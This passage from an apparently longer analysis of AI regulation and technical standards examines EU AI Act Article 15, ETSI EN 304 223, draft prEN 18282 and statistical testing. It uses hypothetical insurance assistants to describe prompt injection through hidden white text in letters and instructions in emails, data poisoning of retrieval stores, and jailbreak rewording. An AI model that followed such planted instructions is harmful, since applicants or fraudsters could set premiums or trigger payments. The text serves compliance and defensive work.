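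### Testing the parts or the whole

Article 15 applies to systems, while machine-learning research is mostly about models. Nolte and colleagues conclude from the list in its paragraph 5 that providers must assess each component and combine the results to determine the system's overall performance.

Testing each component separately can't be enough for the pricing assistant. Suppose its document reader correctly extracts every word in a doctor's letter, including white text on a white background, and its model reliably follows the instructions in its prompt. Each component passes its own test, but together they allow an applicant to set his own premium by hiding an instruction in the letter. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that interdependencies between components make evaluation difficult. Since Article 15 requires the system to be resilient, a provider that tested only the components would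 have little evidence that it had complied.

### Accidents and attacks

The legislative history supports the view of Nolte and colleagues that the Act covers accidental causes of failure under robustness and deliberate ones under cybersecurity. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, written by an expert group, treated resistance to attacks as part of technical robustness, and a Commission white paper did much the same in 2020. The Commission's first draft of the Act moved resistance to attacks to cybersecurity. Recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, still places it under robustness, which Nolte and colleagues plausibly explain as a remnant of the earlier approach.

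The EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act does not follow this division, since a cyber threat under that Act can be accidental or deliberate. This matters because a certificate under the Act can count as proof of compliance with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only to the extent that it covers them. A certificate for ordinary network security would therefore not prove that a language model can withstand hostile text.

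The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to add a similar route. A high-risk system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, is deemed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A recital again limits this to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers. Neither route covers robustness, so the provider needs separate evidence for that.

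The larger problem with dividing failures by cause is that the provider often doesn't know the cause, as with the email asking for $480. It has to design the system to handle both possibilities, however it classifies them.

Nolte and colleagues also infer that the Act is slightly stricter about accidents than about attacks, because it requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. The reason may be that providers have more control over faults in their own systems than over what attackers do.

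The wording does not clearly support this. A provider that did everything possible and still failed would meet the standard "as resilient as possible", whereas "resilient" on its own describes a result. The explanation based on control also fits generative systems poorly. The insurer can't control how thousands of doctors write their letters, but it can decide whether text in a letter may change a premium without the underwriter being told. If either standard should be stricter, it is the one for attacks, because an attacker who finds a weakness will use it repeatedly. The difference will probably have little effect in practice, because the Act qualifies both standards in the same way.

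### How much resilience is enough?

Those qualifications are in Articles 8 and 9. Article 8 requires providers to comply in light of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which roughly means the best methods competent practitioners currently use. Article 9 requires them to manage risks throughout the system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. The provider must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

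Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, compares this with the safety engineering principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a company to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The insurer would have to make a small software change that stopped white text from reaching the pricing assistant's model, but it would not have to spend millions to remove a very slight risk. The cost test is Teichmann's interpretation, and a court might demand more, since Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible".

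The standard can rise because it refers to the state of the art. Suppose similar companies' defences stop 95 of 100 test attacks. A provider whose system stops 94 has a good argument that it complies, and one whose system stops 60 does not, although an attacker could get past either. If the other companies reach 99 two years later, a system that still stops 94 may no longer comply. The Act contains no such figures, and no authority has yet approved a test that would produce them.

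A provider's duty is less clear when nobody has a good defence. Teichmann writes that a provider should not deploy a high-risk system if even state-of-the-art measures leave an unacceptable risk. But he also suggests that the provider of a system that controls an electricity grid might argue that, if nobody yet knows how to solve a problem, the remaining risk is acceptable until someone does. The lack of a known defence could therefore be either a reason to keep the system off the market or an excuse for selling it.

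The first view is closer to the text, because Article 9 makes acceptability a separate condition. A risk does not become acceptable merely because everyone else has it. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, but this limit would rarely exclude an attack on a generative system just because the attack has no known defence. Even if the insurer can't stop the model from following hidden instructions, it can limit the damage, for example by requiring the underwriter to compare each proposed premium with the questionnaire.

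### Does Article 15 cover prompt injection?

Article 15 does not list prompt injection among its attacks. The nearest item is an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake. Instructions hidden in white text in a doctor's letter are a designed input, but a model that follows them arguably makes no mistake in the usual sense, because its developer trained it to follow instructions in its prompt. The Act's terms for this item, "adversarial examples" and "model evasion", also come from research on classifiers, where a mistake is a wrong label.

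But the Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The pricing assistant's purpose is to propose premiums from medical facts, so a premium the applicant dictated is a mistake by that measure. Prompt injection therefore fits the item fairly well.

The provider would have to deal with it even if a court disagreed. Nolte and colleagues note that the list is not exhaustive, and the general duty in paragraph 5 covers any attempt by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. They also place jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, closer to cybersecurity than to robustness.

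Nolte and colleagues propose testing whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by asking whether it would disappear if a non-AI model replaced the AI model. Prompt injection is specific to AI by this test. If the insurer replaced the language model with fixed rules that calculate a premium from the applicant's age and diagnosis codes, a sentence addressed to the assistant would have no effect. A stolen password would still work, so that vulnerability is not specific to AI.

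### Is a user an "unauthorised third party"?

Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties". The applicant who hides text in a doctor's letter is clearly a third party, since he is neither the provider nor the deployer, but the insurer invited him to send the letter. The paragraph covers him if "unauthorised" means doing something without permission, but not if it means having no permission to submit anything to the system.

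The second interpretation is much more sensible. Many attacks on generative systems arrive through inputs that are open to the attacker, and a cybersecurity duty that ignored them would protect mainly against people who gain unauthorized access. Recital 76 also refers to "malicious third parties", which suggests that the lawmakers had the person's intent in mind. Recitals help to interpret the Act but are not themselves binding.

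An underwriter who manipulates the pricing assistant to get her brother a cheap policy is a harder case. She works for the deployer and has permission to use the system, so it is difficult to call her a third party. The European Parliament and Council used the Digital Omnibus to ban certain systems that generate sexual images, and that ban expressly requires safeguards that take account of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". They could have added similar wording to paragraph 5 but did not.

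Article 9 partly fills this gap. Teichmann explains that foreseeable misuse means use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. An employee doing a favour for a relative would fall within this definition. The aai-institute's *Risk Management System*, a guide for engineers, likewise interprets Article 9 as requiring a risk assessment for use outside the intended purpose, "for example by a malicious actor".

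This protection has two limits. Article 9 covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a fraud that costs only the insurer money may not count. The same manipulation would count if the underwriter used it to overcharge applicants of a particular ethnic origin. A recital that Teichmann cites also says providers do not have to train a system specifically against foreseeable misuse. They can instead use access controls, input checks or warnings in the instructions.

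### A standard for systems with no single purpose

All these duties depend on the system's intended purpose, which the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This works well for the pricing assistant because its purpose determines which letters to test, what counts as a wrong premium and which misuse is foreseeable.

A general-purpose chatbot has no such purpose. Its provider may describe it as an assistant for writing, coding and answering questions, and it is hard to say what "as resilient as possible" would mean across all of these. This difficulty mostly doesn't arise under the Act, because Article 15 covers such a system only if someone intends it for a high-risk use.

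Suppose a small employer's personnel manager pastes 200 job applications into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them. Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Under Article 25, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes the provider of that system. The employer would then be responsible for the robustness and cybersecurity of a chatbot that it did not build and can't inspect, and it may not know this.

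In such cases, the amended Article 25 requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one. The European Parliament and Council specify that this includes, where relevant, providing sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. An employer could use this information and access to find out whether text hidden in a CV affects the ranking. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use would be enough, and a cautious chatbot company has good reason to include it.

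The pricing assistant's provider is in a better position because it built a new system on a supplier's model. The amended Article 25 requires the provider and the supplier to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The requirement has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk use, and the exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. The Omnibus also makes breaches of these duties punishable by fines. A European insurer will at least be able to cite this law when it requests the information, which a Canadian insurer has to negotiate for.

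### What the largest models must withstand

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and the duties on attacks apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from very powerful capabilities that could affect the whole EU market or society. The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

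According to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, models should be evaluated, particularly before they first go on the market, and the cybersecurity duty applies whether a model is standalone or part of a product. Recital 115 lists leaks, theft and the circumvention of safety measures among the threats.

Courts are unlikely to treat the "adequate" cybersecurity that the Act requires for models as a lower standard than the "appropriate" level it requires for high-risk systems. The French, German, Spanish and Italian versions use a single word for both, as Nolte and colleagues point out, and all the language versions have equal legal force. Nolte and colleagues still consider a lower standard possible, because a model with many uses faces risks that are harder to identify in advance.

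More importantly, Article 55 has no equivalent of the robustness requirement. Nolte and colleagues found no duty to make general-purpose models resilient to accidental problems such as noisy data or distribution shift, whether or not the models pose systemic risk. They suspect that the political negotiations explain the omission, since the first draft of the Act did not cover these models. One argument for the omission is that robustness is easier to define for a system with a specific task. But a weakness in one popular model can affect thousands of systems built on it, and under this arrangement each system's provider has to discover it separately.

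Adversarial testing under Article 55 won't necessarily help the insurer with attacks either, because it aims to identify and reduce systemic risks. A developer could test thoroughly whether attackers can get the model's help with a biological weapon, but never check whether the model follows an instruction planted in a doctor's letter.

The general-purpose AI code of practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission and published in July 2025, adds detail. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. They must also state which attackers their security measures are meant to stop, including outsiders without state backing as well as insiders. This improves on ISED's code, which does not specify what kind of attacker a system should withstand. But the chapter concerns systemic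 risk, so it too is of limited use to the insurer.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did in 2025, must still show in another way that it complies with Article 55. The European Parliament and Council describe the codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and note that they do not create a presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard does create one, which is why the European standards now in preparation matter so much to providers.

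### Dates and enforcement

The delay in those standards was one of the main reasons for postponing Article 15. The Commission had asked for them by 30 April 2025, according to Nolte and colleagues. When they did not arrive, providers faced a duty to achieve an "appropriate level" with no official explanation of what that meant. The Digital Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, entered into force later that month and sets the following timetable.

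| System or model | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity (Article 55) | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Systems that can foreseeably generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Reasonable and adequate safeguards (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment or health-insurance pricing | Robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | 2 December 2027 |
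| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Developers that released their models before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The rule on sexual images covers a narrow subject, but it applies even to image generators that are not high-risk, and it amounts to a duty to resist attacks by users. A provider breaks it if its system can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under a recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must take account of foreseeable attempts to get around them that need no significant technical modification. A provider whose filter fails against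 a well-known rewording trick would probably be in breach, but a single success by a very inventive user would not by itself prove one. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is more than double the maximum of €15 million or 3% for breaches of Article 15.

High-risk systems already on the market when Article 15 takes effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption applies to a system's type and model, so if one copy was lawfully sold before the deadline, identical copies sold later are also exempt. This makes sense for a machine in a hospital, but it discourages security improvements to software. If the insurer puts its pricing assistant into service in November 2027, it can avoid Article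 15 for as long as it makes no significant design changes. A redesign that separated applicants' documents from the assistant's instructions would make the system safer but could end the exemption. The Commission could reduce the problem by explaining that security improvements do not count as significant changes.

No authority can fine a provider for breaching Article 15 until December 2027. For general-purpose models, the Commission alone enforces the rules, acting through its AI Office, and has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026.

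The European Parliament and Council also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems built on a model developed by the same provider or another company in its group. This would cover a chatbot from a company that trains its own models. The AI Office can demand access to such a system, inspect company premises and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply with an order. It must publish its decisions on non-compliance, which should eventually show what level of robustness it considers appropriate.

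National authorities would still supervise the pricing assistant, because the insurer built it on another company's model. The 27 countries may therefore differ somewhat on how well such a system must withstand a forged letter, at least until the standards and the Commission's guidelines on Article 15 are ready.

### Binding rules outside the EU

Laws elsewhere are either less specific about robustness or limited to very large models. China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to take effective steps to make generated content more accurate and reliable, and to keep their services safe and stable. They apply only to services offered to the public, so they would not cover an assistant that only an insurer's staff can use. The cybersecurity measure for deployers in Canada's code would not cover it either.

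South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It also requires risk-management plans for "high-impact" uses. Unlike Article 15 of the EU AI Act, these general duties do not list specific attacks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also in force since January 2026, is more specific about security but narrower. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. This requirement addresses theft and sabotage of the model, but not attacks on a company's finished system, such as malicious instructions in an email it reads.

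## How do technical standards turn the requirement into things to check?

Technical standards tell an inspector what to check by breaking a general requirement, such as that a system be "resilient", into specific provisions. These specify who must do what, and often what record or test result should show that they did it. Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for example, the insurer's pricing assistant has to resist instructions hidden in white text in a doctor's letter. The insurer could strip out all text that a human reader wouldn't see, then test this on 200 letters with hidden instructions. An inspector could rerun a few of the letters and compare the premiums with those in the insurer's report.

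A provision is checkable if two competent inspectors who see the same system and records will usually reach the same verdict. "Log every payment" is checkable, unlike "be as resilient as possible". But a checkable provision isn't necessarily useful, since an insurer can log every payment and still pay fraudsters.

### What a harmonised standard gives a company

Companies don't have to follow technical standards to comply with the AI Act, but they have a strong incentive to follow harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, authorities presume that a system complying with such a standard meets the legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise.

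Without a harmonised standard, the insurer would have to persuade the authority that its 200 letters were enough. If a standard existed, the insurer could show that it had followed the testing provisions, and the authority would then have to show that the assistant was still not resilient. The authority might do this by getting the assistant to set a premium using a hidden instruction that competitors' systems ignore.

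The presumption extends only to the requirements that a standard covers, and each harmonised standard lists these in an annex. A company that follows a cybersecurity standard therefore gains no presumption that it meets the robustness requirement.

The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards in ten areas, with robustness and cybersecurity as separate items. After they publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it reflects the Act before citing it, so publication alone gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission also notes that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, don't match the quality management that the Act requires. Even a genuine ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may therefore give a supplier no presumption of conformity with the Act.

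### Thirteen principles for AI security

ETSI, another European standards organisation, has already published a standard on AI security. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, covers generative AI whether or not the system is high-risk. It is based on a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI, which the UK government published in January 2025. ETSI issued a technical specification in April 2025 and the European standard in December. The standard's 13 principles cover five phases of a system's life cycle.

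| Phase | Principle | Mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI security threats | Developers, operators, data custodians |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | Developers, operators |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, data custodians |
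| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, data custodians |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and affected entities | Mostly operators |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide security updates | Developers, operators |
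| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers, operators |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, operators |

ETSI's "system operator" is roughly the deployer. A data custodian controls the permissions and integrity of the data a system relies on. If the insurer bought its claims assistant, it is the operator, and also the custodian of the policy database the assistant consults.

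The insurer's customers are harder to classify. They aren't end-users, because they don't use the assistant. ETSI defines "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, which, read literally, excludes a customer whose claim the assistant refuses. This is probably a drafting error, and it matters little because ETSI recommends only a few protections for affected entities.

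The ETSI standard requires more of an insurer that buys its assistant than Canada's code, which assigns such an insurer no robustness or security measures. Under the standard, operators must test a system before deployment, with the developer's support, even if only staff use it. Developers and operators must also publish a policy on how to report vulnerabilities to them, so an insurer that found payment instructions hidden in its invoices would know where to report them.

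### "Shall" and "should"

In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A company that claims to conform has to meet every requirement that applies to it, but it may depart from a recommendation.

The testing principle has six provisions, two of which are requirements. Developers must test what they release as part of a security assessment, and operators must test before deployment. In the other four, ETSI recommends that testers be independent and have relevant skills, that developers share their findings with operators, and that developers check whether outputs allow anyone to reverse-engineer the model or give users unintended influence over the system. A supplier could therefore conform by having the team that built the claims assistant attack it, without sharing the findings with operators.

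ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security testing. But it requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so an insurer that switched models could not rely on last year's results.

### What would count as evidence?

Of the provisions that limit the damage from prompt injection, the one on permissions is the easiest to check. Under ETSI's second principle, developers and operators must ensure that a system's permissions on other systems are "only provided as required for functionality" and that someone has assessed their risks. The insurer could list everything the claims assistant's account can do, why it needs each permission, and how an attacker might use it. The assistant needs to read policies and pay up to $500, but it doesn't need to change customers' bank details. An inspector can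 log in with the assistant's account and try to change a customer's bank details and to pay $501. If both attempts fail, an attacker's email can't make the assistant do either, however it is worded.

The ETSI standard mentions indirect prompt injection only in its introduction, not in its numbered provisions. The provision on threat modelling (working out in advance who might attack a system and how) gives data poisoning and two attacks on the confidentiality of training data as examples. Other provisions, including those on checking inputs and logging the system's actions, do apply to prompt injection, but an insurer that turned the numbered provisions into a checklist could easily miss it.

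ETSI deals better with threats that have no complete solution. It requires developers to tell operators about any security threat they can't resolve, and operators to tell end-users. For the claims assistant, the evidence would be the supplier's written warning that the model may follow instructions contained in an email, and the insurer's warning to its claims handlers. The supplier's warning would contradict any advertising that the assistant is immune to prompt injection.

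On data poisoning, ETSI mostly requires records. It acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Developers must therefore "document how they obtained the public training data", where it came from and how the model uses it. ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as a web page's address, and the time of collection. With good records, an inspector could quickly check whether and when a developer had copied poisoned pages from a known website, though the records would not have kept those pages out of the training data.

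Developers who supply model components to others must also release cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. A matching hash shows that nobody swapped the file on its way to the insurer, but it can't be used to detect poisoning that happened before the developer computed the hash.

ETSI's definition of data poisoning covers only training datasets. Someone who planted a false clause in the insurer's policy database could alter the assistant's decisions without changing any training data. ETSI's requirement to check and clean "data and inputs" could cover this attack, but the insurer would have to work that out itself.

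The broadest provision is much harder to check. It requires developers and operators to ensure that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". The insurer could list the attacks and odd inputs it thought plausible, give the results for each, and show that claims go to a handler when the model is unavailable. Inspectors could still disagree about whether this was enough, because ETSI doesn't specify how many attacks to try or what share may succeed. A separate ETSI specification, TS 104 216, gives guidance on evaluating systems against the standard.

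EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, even though it is a European standard that national standards bodies had to adopt by 30 September 2026. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for Article 15, and ETSI's text has no annex mapping its provisions to the Act. The insurer could still use the standard as supporting evidence for the pricing assistant. The lack of a presumption makes no difference for the claims assistant, because Article 15 doesn't cover it.

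### The draft on cybersecurity

CEN and CENELEC's cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. According to CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), its purpose is to support the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15 for high-risk systems. Under the draft, a provider works out the circumstances in which its system operates, identifies AI-specific vulnerabilities, threats and risks, selects measures, tests them and documents the results. The draft does not cover ordinary network security.

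For each attack listed in Article 15, the draft groups measures by whether they prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control it. Suppose an attacker plants false examples in the pricing assistant's store of past proposals. The insurer could try to prevent this by limiting who can add to the store, and detect it by watching for sudden shifts in premiums. It could respond by disconnecting the store, and resolve the problem by restoring a clean copy. It could control the damage by capping how far any stored example can move a premium. These measures are more specific than the requirement to be "resilient", and an inspector could ask about each one.

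The draft's definitions also settle several questions that the Act leaves open:

- Data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while in use, so it covers the store of past proposals as well as training data.
- Direct and indirect prompt injection have their own entries. An adversarial example is an input with a "small perturbation", which hardly describes a paragraph of instructions hidden in a letter.
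- A model flaw is a weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation that exists independently of any attack.
- The definition of cybersecurity uses Recital 76's phrase "malicious third parties", which supports counting an applicant who hides instructions in a letter as an attacker.

The section on threats related to generative models is about one page long, while the sections on the five kinds of attack and flaw in Article 15 run to about eleven. Those other sections also apply to generative models, but of all the attacks, the insurer most needs guidance on prompt injection.

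The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, and it includes a subsection on acceptance criteria for tests. But its introduction describes a process that depends on the system and its surroundings and does not guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. A universal pass mark, such as a maximum attack success rate, would be hard to reconcile with that freedom. The subsection on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so most providers will probably have to set their own pass marks.

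### When will it be ready?

The draft went out for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, lists 12 January 2027 as the standard's publication date. That would leave the Commission less than eleven months to review and cite it before Article 15 takes effect for listed uses.

Publication in January would also slightly miss the end-of-2026 target for the AI Act standards, which CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to meet in October 2025. A small group of experts was to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the final vote if its enquiry went well. The committee would then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, so the first edition could appear with a serious gap in its page on generative AI even if someone had pointed it out. But without these measures, providers might have had to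 comply with Article 15 before any standard existed.

Standards for robustness are further behind. CEN and CENELEC had planned to cover robustness and accuracy together in prEN 18229-2, and a guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still names that draft as an important reference. But by July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed prEN 18229-2 as a transparency standard. DIN, the German standards body, still shows the draft's old title above a summary that describes transparency, so a provider could easily order the wrong document.

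DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists robustness as a separate project, Part 5, with a start date of 4 August 2026. Accuracy, now Part 4, has the same start date, and neither entry lists a draft. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the accuracy part covers terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. If the robustness part has a similar scope, it is unlikely to set a required level of robustness, because the same level would have to suit both exam grading and health-insurance pricing.

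Until then, providers can borrow methods from international standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, a draft third part of an existing series, describes statistical methods for exploring a wide range of a network's possible inputs. These methods could help the insurer decide how many handwritten letters to test. But the series concerns neural networks, so the insurer would need other ways to test the document reader and the underwriter's approval step.

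### Naming the attacker

A test result means little unless the testers state what kind of attacker they assumed. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, last revised in March 2025, provides terms for describing the attacker. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by when in the system's life they occur. For generative AI, the goals are to disrupt the system, make it produce wrong results, extract private information, or get it to help with something its developer prohibits.

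The insurer could use these categories to describe one attacker as someone who wants an improper payment, can send emails, and has never seen the claims assistant's instructions. Another might be a former employee who has read them. A defence that stops the first may fail against the second, so a reported attack success rate of 3% is uninformative unless readers know which attacker the testers simulated. The draft prEN 18282 has a subsection on assumptions about what the attacker knows, which should make it easier to notice when a report leaves this information out.

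AI 100-2 is a taxonomy and sets no requirements. NIST's work on controls, the safeguards an organisation puts in place, comes closer to a checklist. In August 2025, NIST proposed "overlays" that adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including generative assistants, single agents and groups of agents. The catalogue includes a control on least privilege, which means giving each account only the access it needs. An overlay for agents could specify how this applies to a model that chooses its own actions, such as a claims assistant that decides when to pay.

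### Paperwork or pass marks?

The main objection to standards such as ETSI's is that a company could meet many of the provisions by completing paperwork, without making its assistant much harder to fool. One insurer might try twenty old attacks on its assistant while another hires specialists to try 2,000 new ones, and both would have carried out the test that ETSI requires. ETSI also lets operators consider cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" when choosing controls, although customers may bear much of the harm. An operator may even use a poorly documented or poorly secured model if it justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risk and adds controls.

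The usual reply is that fixed thresholds would be worse. If a standard allowed no more than 2% of a published list of attacks to succeed, developers would tune their systems to that list, and attackers would use something else. The list would also go out of date faster than anyone could revise it. In December 2025, ETSI published a reference to the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, which NIST had replaced nine months earlier. And a 2% success rate may be tolerable when an underwriter reviews every premium, but not when an assistant pays claims by itself.

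This reply is convincing for attack success rates, but not for every fixed rule. A limit on what a system can do, such as "the assistant cannot change bank details", goes out of date slowly because it doesn't depend on which attacks exist, and an inspector can check it quickly. Standards could set more limits like this for each type of use, and ETSI's provision on permissions already comes close to doing so.

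A standard could require the provider to set a maximum acceptable attack success rate before testing, describe the attacker it assumes, and hand over the results even if the system fails. The provider might set a lenient limit, but Article 13 requires it to state in the instructions for use the level of cybersecurity it tested against, so customers and authorities can compare that level with those of its competitors.

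## How can a system be tested for situations nobody listed in advance?

Nobody can list every situation in advance, and a strict pass mark is of little use if the test leaves out the situations where the system fails. Testers can still estimate how much their list leaves out. They can also check whether the system stops or calls a person when it encounters something it can't handle. These methods suit variation that arises by chance, but adversarial testing works differently.

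Some situations are expected. The insurer knows that customers will claim for burst pipes and attach typed invoices, so it can write test claims for both. Many more are foreseeable although nobody has listed them, such as an invoice in Portuguese or a claim from the executor of a customer who has died. An experienced handler could think of dozens in an afternoon, and reading last year's emails would turn up more. Unforeseen situations are the ones that neither method would find, and it is hard to give an example because anyone who can describe one in advance has foreseen it.

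The insurer can test expected situations directly and find many foreseeable ones by sampling real claims and altering them. For unforeseen situations, it can measure how well the assistant handles kinds of claims its developers never worked on, and limit the damage from its mistakes.

### Writing down the range of use

Before anyone can call a claim unusual, the insurer has to write down which claims the assistant is meant to handle. "Household claims" is too vague to test. A usable description lists the permitted values for each feature of a claim: household policies only, English or French, attachments of up to 20 pages, losses in the past year, and payments of up to $500. It also specifies what should happen to all other claims, which in this case go to a handler.

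Such a description also helps testers find combinations of features that cause trouble. The assistant may handle a French email and a sideways photograph separately, but fail when a claim includes both. If the insurer lists six features with four values each, the 4^6 = 4,096 combinations are too many for handlers to check by hand. Pairwise testing includes every pair of values at least once, which takes only about two dozen well-chosen claims. It can miss a failure that depends on three features at once.

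### Sampling real claims

Test cases written from memory tend to be tidy. The insurer can instead draw claims at random from those it has received, ask experienced handlers to decide each one without seeing the assistant's answer, and then run the assistant on the same files. Before launch, it can also run the assistant in shadow, where the assistant processes live claims but only the testers see its decisions, and handlers settle the claims as before.

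A random sample contains few rare claims. If one claim in 50 comes with a handwritten invoice, a sample of 500 will include about ten, too few to measure reliably how well the system handles them. The insurer can draw another 200 claims with handwritten invoices, but when it calculates an overall score, it has to weight all such claims so that together they count for a fiftieth of the total.

Testers can also use the sample to estimate how many future emails will contain kinds of request that it doesn't include. Suppose handlers sort 2,000 sampled emails by what the customer wants, and 40 kinds of request appear exactly once. Then roughly 40/2,000, or 2%, of future emails will be of a kind not in the sample. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The sample could easily have missed the kinds that appear only once, so it has probably missed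 others like them. For an insurer with 20,000 emails a year, 2% means about 400 requests of a kind that no tester has looked at. The figure depends on how finely the handlers sort the emails, and it assumes that next year's customers will write about much the same things as last year's, which they won't after a hailstorm.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose the assistant decides all 3,000 sampled claims correctly. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If the claims are independent of each other, the probability that n of them all go well is

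(1 − p)^n.

When p is small this probability can be quite high, so a clean result doesn't rule such a p out. The usual convention is to reject any p that would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

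*Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule is common in drug safety, where a side effect that no patient had in a trial may still appear once many more people take the drug. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require companies to use it in such cases. Applied to claims, it gives these limits.

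| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 20,000 claims a year | Failures in 200,000 claims a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 | 20 |

These are upper limits, and the assistant may well do much better. A single failure in the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the insurer then repairs the fault, it needs a clean result on new claims before it can use 3/n again, because it has now fitted the assistant to the original 3,000.

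The limit holds only for claims like those in the sample, and it is much higher for a small group within the sample. If 60 of the 3,000 claims had handwritten invoices, the failure rate for handwritten invoices could still be 5%. Rewording each of 300 claims ten times does not produce 3,000 independent tests, because an assistant that misreads a policy clause will probably misread it in all ten versions. The insurer should therefore calculate with a number much closer to 300.

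A clean result also depends on how well the testers looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting "zero events". If the insurer's reviewers notice only half of the wrong payments, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### Changing the wording, the files and the tools

Testers can create more test cases from each real claim by altering it in ways that should not affect the decision. They might rephrase the email, blur the photograph or remove a blank page from the invoice, then compare the assistant's decisions on the original and altered claims.

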